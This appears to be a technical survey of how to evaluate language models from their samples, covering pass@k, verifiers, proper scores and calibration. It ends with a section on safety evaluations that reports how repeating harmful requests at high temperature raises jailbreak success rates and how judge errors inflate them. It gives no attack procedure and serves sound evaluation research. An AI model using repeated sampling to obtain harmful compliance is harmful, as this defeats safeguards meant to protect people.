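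*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k, the accuracy of the returned answer, and the selector's accuracy on tasks where at least one output is right. The last figure can overstate how well a selector chooses. The majority vote in the table scores 72.2/91.9, or 79%, but a random pick scores 74%, because most of the outputs on easy questions are right.

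pass@k is a ceiling only for systems that return one of the original outputs. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses the verifier's assessments to produce better candidates, and a new candidate can be right when all the originals were wrong.

### Majority vote

A majority vote compares only the final answers and returns the most common one. It needs no second model, but it works only for answers short enough to match. It is poorly suited to programs because two correct ones are rarely identical.

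As the number of samples N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing it. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer, and its accuracy on a benchmark converges to the share of problems where that answer is right. A correct answer with a probability of 30% wins if every wrong answer has at most 10%, but loses if one wrong answer has 40%. In the second case, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

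The accuracy of a majority vote can therefore rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Suppose every problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the model gives the right one 90% of the time on half of the problems and 45% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right 67.5% of the time. A vote is right about 70% of the time with five samples and 58% with 101, and its accuracy approaches 50% as more are added.

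Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model, and the one that improved most over the same range rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. As they point out, a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples can't change which answer is most common. Iyengar analysed the same samples and found that a single one was right 27% of the time and that the majority vote levelled off near 43%, so voting recovered less than a quarter of the oracle's gain.

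A vote is still hard to beat when most answers are already right. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that no verifier beat the vote where the vote was close to the ceiling. It recommends first measuring the vote's accuracy on some labelled examples, since this takes no extra model calls once the samples exist.

### Reward models and trained verifiers

Because a reward model scores each output separately, best-of-N selection can find a correct answer that occurs only once.

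In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained such a verifier on a model's own attempts. They labelled each attempt using known answers or unit tests, trained the generator on the correct ones, and trained the verifier to prefer correct attempts to incorrect ones. Choosing the output the verifier ranked highest out of 64 beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in programming.

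In an idealised case where scores and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, the selector recovers a share ρ of the oracle's gain, regardless of the number of samples. For example, an output that scores three standard deviations above average has an expected quality 3ρ standard deviations above average. When *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated this with a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 samples, the selector recovered 50.2% of the gain.

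Real scores may be much less reliable at the top than on average, and a larger N takes more of its picks from the top. For right-or-wrong outputs, Iyengar proves that accuracy converges to the share of right outputs among those with the very highest scores. Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and the reward model sorts them like this:

| Score | Share of outputs | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|
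| Top | 1% | 0% |
| High | 50% | 80% |
| Low | 49% | 20% |

If the rare top-scoring group consists of wrong answers written in an unusually confident style, best-of-N accuracy rises from 50% with one sample to about 74% with six, then falls to 29% with 100, because 100 samples usually include one of those wrong answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues that found the same pattern. As they optimised harder against a fixed reward model, its score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

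### Estimating best-of-k accuracy

An evaluator could measure a verifier's accuracy by repeatedly drawing k outputs and checking the one it prefers, but this is noisy and expensive. Hosseini and colleagues give a formula that uses a fixed set of N outputs more efficiently. Sort the outputs from highest to lowest verifier score, number them from 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if output i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

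Best-of-k = Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) αᵢ / C(N, k), summing over i from 0 to N − k

Output i has the highest score in a group of k only if the other k − 1 members all rank below it. There are N − i − 1 lower-ranked outputs to choose them from, so the binomial coefficient counts the groups in which the verifier would pick output i.

Suppose the verifier ranks five outputs and only the second and third are right. Of the ten pairs, the verifier picks the second output in three and the third in two, so best-of-2 is 50%. Pass@1 is 40% and pass@2 is 70%, so the verifier recovers a third of the oracle's gain. If the verifier had ranked both right outputs first, the formula would give 70%, because it reduces to the standard pass@k estimate when every right output outranks every wrong one.

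The formula assumes that no two scores are equal. If the system breaks ties at random, the evaluator can replace each αᵢ in a tied group with the group's average α. The formula doesn't work for a majority vote, because an answer's number of votes depends on which other outputs are drawn with it. The evaluator instead has to take the vote in many random sets of k outputs.

### Checkers that accept or reject

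Some selectors give each output a verdict instead of a score. Suppose a checker accepts right outputs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the system returns a random accepted output. If a single output is right with probability p, it is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The accuracy of accepted outputs is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

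The accuracy above doesn't depend on N. Drawing more outputs only makes the checker more likely to accept at least one. If the checker accepts a given output with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, the success rate after N draws is that accuracy multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N.

With p = 0.05, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the results are:

| Outputs drawn | pass@k | Success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.8% |
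| 10 | 40% | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The checker judges 95% of outputs correctly, but wrong outputs are 19 times as common as right ones, so half of those it accepts are wrong. With the same checker, 95% of accepted outputs would be right on a problem with p = 0.5, but only 16% on one with p = 0.01. Its acceptances are therefore least reliable on the hard problems that need the most samples.

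*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how a checker's errors affect accuracy, using 32 answers from a small model to each of 512 school mathematics questions. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and selecting with a perfect checker raised accuracy to 77.2%. When the researchers flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%. When they flipped 30%, it fell to 28.7%, well below the 45.5% reached by majority vote. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer reached 21.3%, about as accurate as a random pick.

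A wrong output can also be worse than no output. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave a system one point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for an incorrect one, and gave zero points if no program passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though attempts themselves carried no penalty, and for some weak models it was zero. Suppose half of the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, the checker is the one above, and a wrong program loses four points. The formula then gives two as the best number of attempts. With five or more, the average score is negative, because most of the additional accepted programs are wrong answers to hard problems.

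### Unit tests

Unit tests are checkers of this kind, and they miss errors that their inputs don't trigger. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs with the original HumanEval tests, then graded them with a much larger set. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Many of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

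Iyengar finds that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests, rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues compare a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Their finding and Iyengar's can both hold if strong models make fewer mistakes but subtler ones. For example, if the tests accept every right program, about 12% of passing programs are wrong when p = 0.1 and f = 1.5%, but only about 3% are when p = 0.9 and f = 31%. Because f can rise with ability, an evaluator who switches to a stronger generator has to measure it again.

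Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, supposedly correct reference solutions failed the tests on 35 of 122 problems. These errors lower t, which matters less than f if more samples are available. They also lower pass@k when the same tests serve as the oracle.

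Users rarely have a finished set of tests, so a system may have to write its own. The program and the tests can then share an error. If a model misreads "sort by date" as oldest first when the user wanted newest first, its program and tests will agree, but both will be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and leave open how their results would change with generated tests.

### Models as judges

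A language model can judge an output by reading the problem and the proposed answer. If it judges its own outputs, it has no more information than when it wrote them, but checking an answer may be easier than solving the problem.

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, tested self-selection on research code. In each of 85 tasks, an agent had to rewrite a function missing from a published paper's code, run the experiment, and get within 5% of the original code's results. GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 35.3% and a pass@5 of 48.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31.8% and 42.2%. Letting each model choose among its own attempts helped somewhat but left a substantial gap to pass@5. The paper shows the self-selected rates only in a chart. The oracle's entire gain was about 11 tasks for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, too few to measure the recovered share precisely.

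A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with 50% accuracy, requiring outputs to pass two independent checks would lower f from 0.05 to 0.0025 and raise accuracy to about 95%, if correct outputs still passed at the same rate. But if a fifth of the wrong outputs that pass once would pass every time, f can't fall below 0.01, and accuracy can't exceed 83% however many checks the system runs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls such errors blind spots and notes that they are more common with stronger generators.

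Iyengar measured this with eight judges. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, nine calls improved accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

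Filtering by a judge's score can do harm when there is only one sample. For an agent that fixes software issues, Iyengar found that discarding fixes with a judge's score below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt. Some of the discarded fixes were correct, and there were no other attempts to replace them.

A strong judge may also improve accuracy by solving the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* tests for this by having the verifier answer each question without seeing the candidates. On one video benchmark, a verifier called Muse was about one point more accurate when it answered alone than when it chose among another model's answers, so sampling the other model wasted computation. A report on a selector should therefore include the judge's accuracy when it answers alone.

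A judge's test accuracy helps evaluators choose between judges only if the wrong answers in the test resemble those that the generator produces. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared two judges on wrong answers that denied an event in the video. The first scored 81.9% and the second 55.8%, but the first kept most of its accuracy without the video, so it was probably detecting the wording of the denials. When the judges had to pick answers, the first was right about 48% of the time and the second about 53%.

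### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so f is practically zero. The formula then gives an accuracy of pt/pt, or 100%, for any problem the model can sometimes solve in a form that Lean accepts. Rejecting correct proofs only slows the search. If the checker timed out on half of them, the system would need about twice as many samples. The selector is essentially the same program an evaluator would use as the oracle, so pass@k describes what a user can get.

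Lean can reliably identify a correct solution only if a person or the model writes the proof in Lean's language and the formal statement matches the original problem. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes that formal statement, so if the translation accidentally makes the problem easier, a larger N makes the system more likely to find a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The largest example so far is OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), which presents an unreleased model's results on open problems, with Lean proofs for some of them. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% in special cases. They put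 the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%.

For the results with Lean proofs, the remaining step is to compare the formal statements with the original problems. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had done this four days after the release. Without a Lean proof, readers have to find any errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

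### Why the number of problems attempted matters

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or advanced about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). So a selector's main task was probably to recognise which problems had a valid result, rather than to find the best of many attempts at one problem.

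A list of solved problems does not show how likely the model is to solve the next one. A model that solved 372 problems has a success rate of 100% if it tried only those and 9% if it tried 4,000, though the proofs are equally valid either way. OpenAI had published a smaller set in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that the company had not said how many problems it had failed to solve. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made the same criticism.

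Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in the October release took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the cost per problem solved or advanced nearly 11 times as high, about $1,100 to $11,000.

When the checker is imperfect, the number of attempts also affects how many published results are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems and solves 300, and reviewers accept every correct proof but also 1% of the 3,700 incorrect ones. They would publish 337 results, of which 37, or 11%, would be wrong. If the model had solved the same 300 problems in only 400 attempts, the reviewers would accept one wrong proof. A Lean proof of the right statement avoids this problem, but the success rate and the cost still depend on the number of attempts.

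When outsiders choose a fixed set of problems, readers can tell how many a model attempted. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* shared its model's attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. Experts still had to decide which proofs were correct.

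## Proper scores for sampled text and answers

Sentences, unlike paths on a map, have no distance between them. For short answers, though, an evaluator can tell whether two are the same, which is enough to compute a proper score. What the score measures depends on what the model's distribution is supposed to match.

In dialogue, surveys and simulations of people, many outputs are acceptable, and the distribution of the model's outputs should match that of a population. If 30% of people would answer "yes" to a survey question, about 30% of the model's simulated respondents should too. One person's answer is a single draw from the population, just as a recorded path is one draw from the possible futures.

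An arithmetic or trivia question has only one right answer, so an ideal model gives it every time. Real models don't always do this, and the share of samples that agree on an answer can serve as the model's confidence in it.

### Two samples and a reference answer

Let P(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let y be the reference answer. When there are many possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them:

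Σa (P(a) − 1[a = y])² = 1 − 2P(y) + Σa P(a)²

Here 1[a = y] is 1 if a is the reference answer and 0 otherwise. (With only two possible answers, this is twice the Brier score in the earlier examples.)

Many commercial models don't reveal P. But P(y) is the chance that a sample matches the reference, and ΣP(a)² is the chance that two independent samples match each other. With two samples x1 and x2, the expected value of the following estimate is therefore exactly the Brier score:

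1 − 1[x1 = y] − 1[x2 = y] + 1[x1 = x2]

The estimate is 0 if at least one sample is right, 1 if the two samples give different wrong answers, and 2 if they give the same wrong answer. Its expected value is the probability that both samples are wrong plus the probability that both give the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. One spreads its errors evenly over eight wrong answers, and the other gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong.

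| Model's errors | pass@1 | Both samples wrong | Same wrong answer twice | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over eight answers | 60% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| One repeated answer | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

pass@1 can't tell these models apart. Neither can pass@k or pass^k, because they depend only on how often the model is right.

With K samples, the evaluator averages the estimate over all pairs. If c samples are right and answer a occurs nₐ times, the result is

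1 − 2c/K + Σa nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (K(K − 1))

For example, if six of ten samples are right, three have the same wrong answer and one has a different wrong answer, the estimate is 1 − 1.2 + 36/90 = 0.20. The samples must be independent, as for the fair energy score.

### Which scores samples can estimate

*Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2023) shows which proper scores are possible when an evaluator can draw samples from a model but can't see its probabilities. The expected score must be a polynomial in those probabilities, and its degree can't exceed the number of samples.

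The Brier score has degree two, so it needs two samples from the model and one reference answer. This holds for any number of possible outputs, even every sentence up to some length. Replacing P with the observed frequencies doesn't work, for the same reason that the plug-in energy score favours narrow forecasts.

No score based on a single sample can be strictly proper because, as with the average error of a set of paths, a model does best by always giving the answer with the best expected score. Checking one sample at a time against references from a varied population therefore rewards a model for always giving the most common answer.

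The log score is not a polynomial in the model's probabilities, so no fixed number of samples can give an unbiased estimate of it. Kimpara and colleagues therefore make the number of samples random, with no upper limit. A simpler scheme shows why this can work. It draws samples until one matches the reference y. If the first match is on draw T, the score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1), or 0 if T = 1. The expected value of this score is exactly −log P(y). But the scheme takes 1/P(y) draws on average, which is impractical for a sentence with a probability of one in a billion.

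### Training and testing language models

Scoring from samples is unnecessary when a model's probabilities are available. The log score of a text is the sum of the log scores of its tokens, and Gao and Sun used it to compare language models on Wikipedia text. It is also the usual training loss, because it is the only strictly proper score that depends only on the probability of the observed text. The Brier score of a sentence, by contrast, would require a sum over every possible sentence.

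*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids that sum by applying the Brier score to each token, given the text before it. Each token's score then requires a sum over only the vocabulary, and if every next-token probability is right, so is the probability of the whole text. Models trained this way from scratch learned more slowly and ended up worse than models trained with the log score.

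Fine-tuning gave better results. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions with each loss and tested it on four translation tasks. The Brier loss raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 17.6 to 20.9, and from 20.7 to 22.4 for LLaMA-13B. These translations came from a search for a single high-probability output, so the gains don't show that the models' samples had a better spread.

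The network in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) predicts a vector that a decoder turns into several tokens at once. The model therefore can't provide the probability of a text, which makes the two-sample estimate essential. The researchers train the network with the fair energy score on eight sampled vectors per step. They can't use that score to compare different models, because the distances between vectors depend on how each decoder arranges them.

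They therefore propose BrierLM. The evaluator gives the model real text up to some point, draws two continuations, and checks whether they match the real continuation and each other. The check covers the first token, then the first two, three and four tokens together. For each length, the evaluator subtracts the two-sample estimate from 1, so that higher is better, and averages over many positions. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four averages, multiplied by 100.

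Each average is highest for the true distribution, so their geometric mean is too. Even a perfect model scores below 100, because real text is partly unpredictable. If two continuations were always equally likely, the best possible score would be 50. The geometric mean can't be used if an average is negative, which can happen when a model keeps repeating the same wrong continuation.

On conventional language models, for which both measures are available, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with the log loss. The comparison included many checkpoints from the same training runs, and both measures improve as a model trains, so the correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model with the Brier score, its Brier score improved while its log loss got much worse. BrierLM can therefore track training progress and still rank two similar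 models differently from the log loss.

BrierLM tests only short continuations of real text. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that work with continuous vectors, describes two common measures for whole generated texts: how predictable the text is to another language model, and how varied the tokens are within each sample. Neither compares one sample with another, so a model that always wrote the same fluent, varied paragraph could do well on both.

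### Grouping answers by meaning

Exact matching fails for longer outputs because two sampled paragraphs almost never match each other or the reference. The two-sample estimate is therefore nearly always 1, however good the model is.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) shows this problem in a comparison of a model's answers with a target distribution. The model gave almost no probability to the exact wording of the target answers, so its distance from the target stayed near 0.5 however good or bad the answers were. The researchers then generated 100 answers per question, grouped them, and found that for about 30% of the questions, none of the original model's answers matched the target distribution. Fine-tuning reduced this share to 20% on test questions.

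Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It isn't a polynomial in those probabilities, so sample frequencies give a biased estimate. If ten answers are equally likely, the estimate from 100 samples of a perfect model averages about 0.12, although the true distance is 0. The sample-based Brier score avoids this bias.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines grouping as a function that assigns every output to exactly one class. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all become "Paris". For mathematics, the paper's software usually extracts the final answer. For other questions, a second language model reduces each response to a short standard answer.

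Asking a judge whether each pair of outputs agrees can make the score improper. Suppose half of a population drinks tea in the morning and half drinks coffee. A judge might decide that "a hot drink" agrees with both, although tea and coffee don't agree. A model that always answers "a hot drink" then gets a perfect score of 0, while an accurate model gets 0.5. Assigning each output to one class prevents this.

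Even with proper classes, the score ignores differences within a class. If the grouping uses only the city, "Paris" and "Paris, the capital since 1950" count as the same answer, so the false date doesn't affect the model's score.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, ideally placing texts with similar meanings close together. An evaluator can then apply the energy score or another kernel score to these vectors. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) points out that kernel scores need only one sample from the target distribution, so they work even if each prompt has a single human reply.

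Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, had several human replies per prompt, so they could estimate the energy distance directly. They fine-tuned two models on answers people had written on Reddit or StackExchange. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the models to favour the preferred answer in each pair of human-written answers.

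In all four combinations of model and dataset, DPO moved the fine-tuned model's samples away from the human answers. For Qwen on StackExchange, the energy distance rose by 0.051, while random splits of one model's samples gave differences of at most 0.015. This happens because DPO trains the model to favor the answers readers prefer. Suppose half of people write short answers and half write long ones, and readers prefer the long ones. If preference training triples the odds of a long answer, a model that started at 50% will write long answers 75% of the time. It then matches the people who wrote the answers less closely, though it may be a better assistant.

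When Yuan and colleagues applied DPO to the original models, which they had not fitted to human answers, the samples moved closer to human answers in three of the four combinations. The pairs were also examples of how people write, so the models could learn that from them.

These results hold only for features that the embedding preserves, because the energy score is strictly proper for the distribution of vectors but not for the distribution of texts. If an embedding model gives "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" nearly the same vector, the score will barely change when a generative model outputs one instead of the other.

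### Simulated people

Researchers who use language models as survey respondents need the whole distribution of answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to 22 main questions. Ranking the questions by average answer gave a fairly similar order for simulated and real respondents (correlation 0.71), but the simulated answers varied too little. For one question, 85% of simulated respondents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones. An evaluator who looked only at averages could miss much of this error.

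Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that a model playing the same person gave the same answer every time on more than half the questions in an opinion benchmark. Asking the model in a single call to describe the distribution of answers more than halved the error against real survey data. The evaluator can score this description with the ordinary Brier score, but that score doesn't apply to the model's samples.

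The choice of questions can also determine which model scores higher. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models, which have had no instruction training, were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed.

In dialogue, a real user's reply is only one of many that the user could have written. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a simulated user to write replies that a judge can't distinguish from the real user's. In both human and automated evaluations, this worked better than training the simulator to match the recorded reply. But the single-sample result still applies if a fixed judge sees one reply at a time. The simulator then does best by always giving the reply that the judge rates most human, so evaluators need to test variety separately.

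### When only one answer is right

The main objection to using proper scores here is that someone who asks a mathematics model to solve a problem wants the right answer, not a calibrated spread of answers. A user who sees one answer and always accepts it should indeed care about pass@1.

When only one answer is right, a model must give that answer every time to get a perfect Brier score. The score also reflects whether the model's mistakes are detectable, which matters to a user who can decline to answer or try again.

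For example, suppose we test the two models from the start of this section on a task where a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and giving no answer earns zero. The system draws two samples and answers only if they agree.

| Model's errors | Samples agree | Right when they agree | Points if it always answers | Points if it answers only on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over eight answers | 38% | 95% | −1.00 | +0.28 |
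| One repeated answer | 52% | 69% | −1.00 | −0.28 |

Agreement is a useful signal for the model with scattered errors, but not a good enough one for the model that repeats its mistake. Both models have a pass@1 of 60%, so pass@1 would not show this difference.

The Brier score can't replace pass@1 either. A model that is right 70% of the time and otherwise repeats one wrong answer scores 0.18, the same as the 60% model with scattered errors, but a user who takes the first answer would do better with the 70% model. For a model that gives the same answer every time, the Brier score is twice the error rate, so it adds no information.

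### Agreement as confidence

A system can use the share of samples that support an answer to decide whether to trust it. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this share is too high on average when the same samples are also used to pick the most common answer. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one gets 62% of ten samples on average, although its true probability is 50%.

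Their solution is to choose the answer with one set of samples and measure how often it appears in another. In most cases across three benchmarks and five commercial models, this gave a lower calibration error than asking the model for its confidence. They also warn that a model can give the same answer in every sample and still be wrong.

How well agreement predicts accuracy depends on the model's training. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments, with 50 samples per question. Base models that answered without first writing out their reasoning were nearly always well calibrated. This is because a predictably overconfident model could lower its log loss by becoming less confident. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, calibration remained good after supervised fine-tuning but became much worse after DPO.

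Reasoning can have the opposite effect. On school mathematics problems, base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident, because many samples disagreed with their most common answer even though it was almost always right. Temperature also affects calibration, since lowering it makes samples agree more often without adding knowledge. An evaluator therefore has to measure calibration with the prompt and temperature that the deployed system will use.

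A model can also state its confidence directly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has models answer four-choice questions and give the probability that each answer is right, then computes the Brier score of that probability. If a model refuses to answer, the benchmark counts the refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions.

This version of the Brier score should be reported alongside pass@1, because a less accurate model can get a better score. A model that guesses at random and reports 25% scores 0.1875. A model that is right half of the time and reports 50% scores 0.25, which is worse. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers and reports 0% gets a perfect score of 0. The sample-based Brier score doesn't have this flaw, because it compares the answers themselves with the reference.

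*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) solves the problem for training by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The log score doesn't work in place of the Brier score, because an answer that is right half the time would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence.

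## Safety evaluations, where one bad output can decide

pass@k overstates what most users get, but not always what an attacker gets. If a single success is enough to cause the harm and the attacker can recognise it, the attacker is the selector, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is the risk itself.

### Whether the attacker can tell what works

A software exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it. An attacker can often run one against a private copy of the program and see immediately whether it works. An exploit that doesn't work almost never passes this test, so the attacker has a selector nearly as reliable as the proof checker Lean. If 1% of a model's exploits work, an attacker who generates 100 and tests them all has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does.

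Suppose 1% of the laboratory protocols a model writes for making a dangerous substance would work. A novice can't tell which ones by reading them, and each trial may take weeks and need materials that are hard to get. A set of 100 protocols has a 63% chance of containing one that works, but a novice who can try only one has a 1% chance of success, or about 5% with five tries. The relevant k is the number of outputs the attacker can test, which may be far smaller than the number the model can generate.

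Expertise raises that chance. If a chemist accepts 90% of the working protocols and rejects 90% of the others, about 8% of the accepted ones work. That is eight times the novice's chance on a single trial, but still far below 63%.

The at-least-one score therefore overstates how likely the novice is to make the substance. It may not overstate the total harm, because a failed attempt can also injure people. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that incoherent or partly useful answers may still be harmful in some contexts. They add that for harassment, the text may itself be the harm, so nobody has to test whether it works.

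Some harms happen without a selector picking the bad output. For example, an AI agent might delete a customer's files in one run out of 10,000. The relevant k is then the number of times customers run the agent.

### What an attack success rate counts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report jailbreak success as an attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the ASR is 1% by the first definition. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the ASR by the second definition is about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400, even though each attempt is still equally likely to succeed.

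*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

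Their main example of the same mistake is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and judged the one that a scoring model ranked as most harmful, but they judged a single response from the established method. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two figures don't show which method is more effective.

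Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of such a gain comes from repetition alone. They gave two versions of Llama 2 the same 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The share of individual responses that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success among their 49 responses rose with temperature.

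The two measures diverged because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. The chance of success fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero. The example below has a similar pattern, with 100 requests in each row.

| Chance of success per response | One response | At least one of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on 20 requests, 0% on 80 | 20% | 20% |
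| 80% on 20 requests, 5% on 80 | 20% | 94% |

A developer who tested only single responses would see no difference between these two settings.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the request. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods using about 50 attempts each. On one version of Llama 2, the best method had an ASR of 88%, and most were below 60%. Repeating each original request 50 times at a high temperature gave 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable, but a high ASR is clearly little evidence for a new method unless the method also beats plain repetition.

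The 83% is also a weaker measure of danger than it seems, because many of the 160 requests are harmless and answering them still raises the ASR. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break it in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

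The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on Vicuna-7B. The first had an attack success rate of 32% with one response per request, and the second had 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five responses, the first had 66% and the second 16%. The second method also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

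### A judge's mistakes accumulate too

An evaluator who draws 100 responses to each of hundreds of requests can't read them all, so a program or another language model usually decides which ones are harmful. If this judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of K harmless responses is

1 − (1 − f)^K

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses (f = 1%), the chance that it flags at least one is 39.5% for 50 responses and 63% for 100. A perfectly safe model would therefore get an ASR of 63% with 100 responses, even though the judge labels 99% of them correctly. Keeping the ASR below 5% with 100 responses would require a judge that wrongly flags at most about one in 2,000 harmless responses.

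The judge's mistakes also make safe and unsafe models look more alike. The table assumes the judge detects 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| True chance of harm per response | At least one harmful response in 100 | ASR the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 66% |
| 1% | 63% | 84% |

A judge's mistakes are rarely independent. If it always wrongly flags the responses to one request in 100 and is otherwise perfect, the false ASR stays at 1% however many responses are sampled. Accuracy on single responses is therefore not enough to predict the error in an at-least-one score. The evaluator has to check the judge on complete sets of responses, or have people read the responses it flagged. With 100 requests and 100 harmless responses to each, a 1% false-positive rate means people would have to read about 100 of the 10,000 responses.

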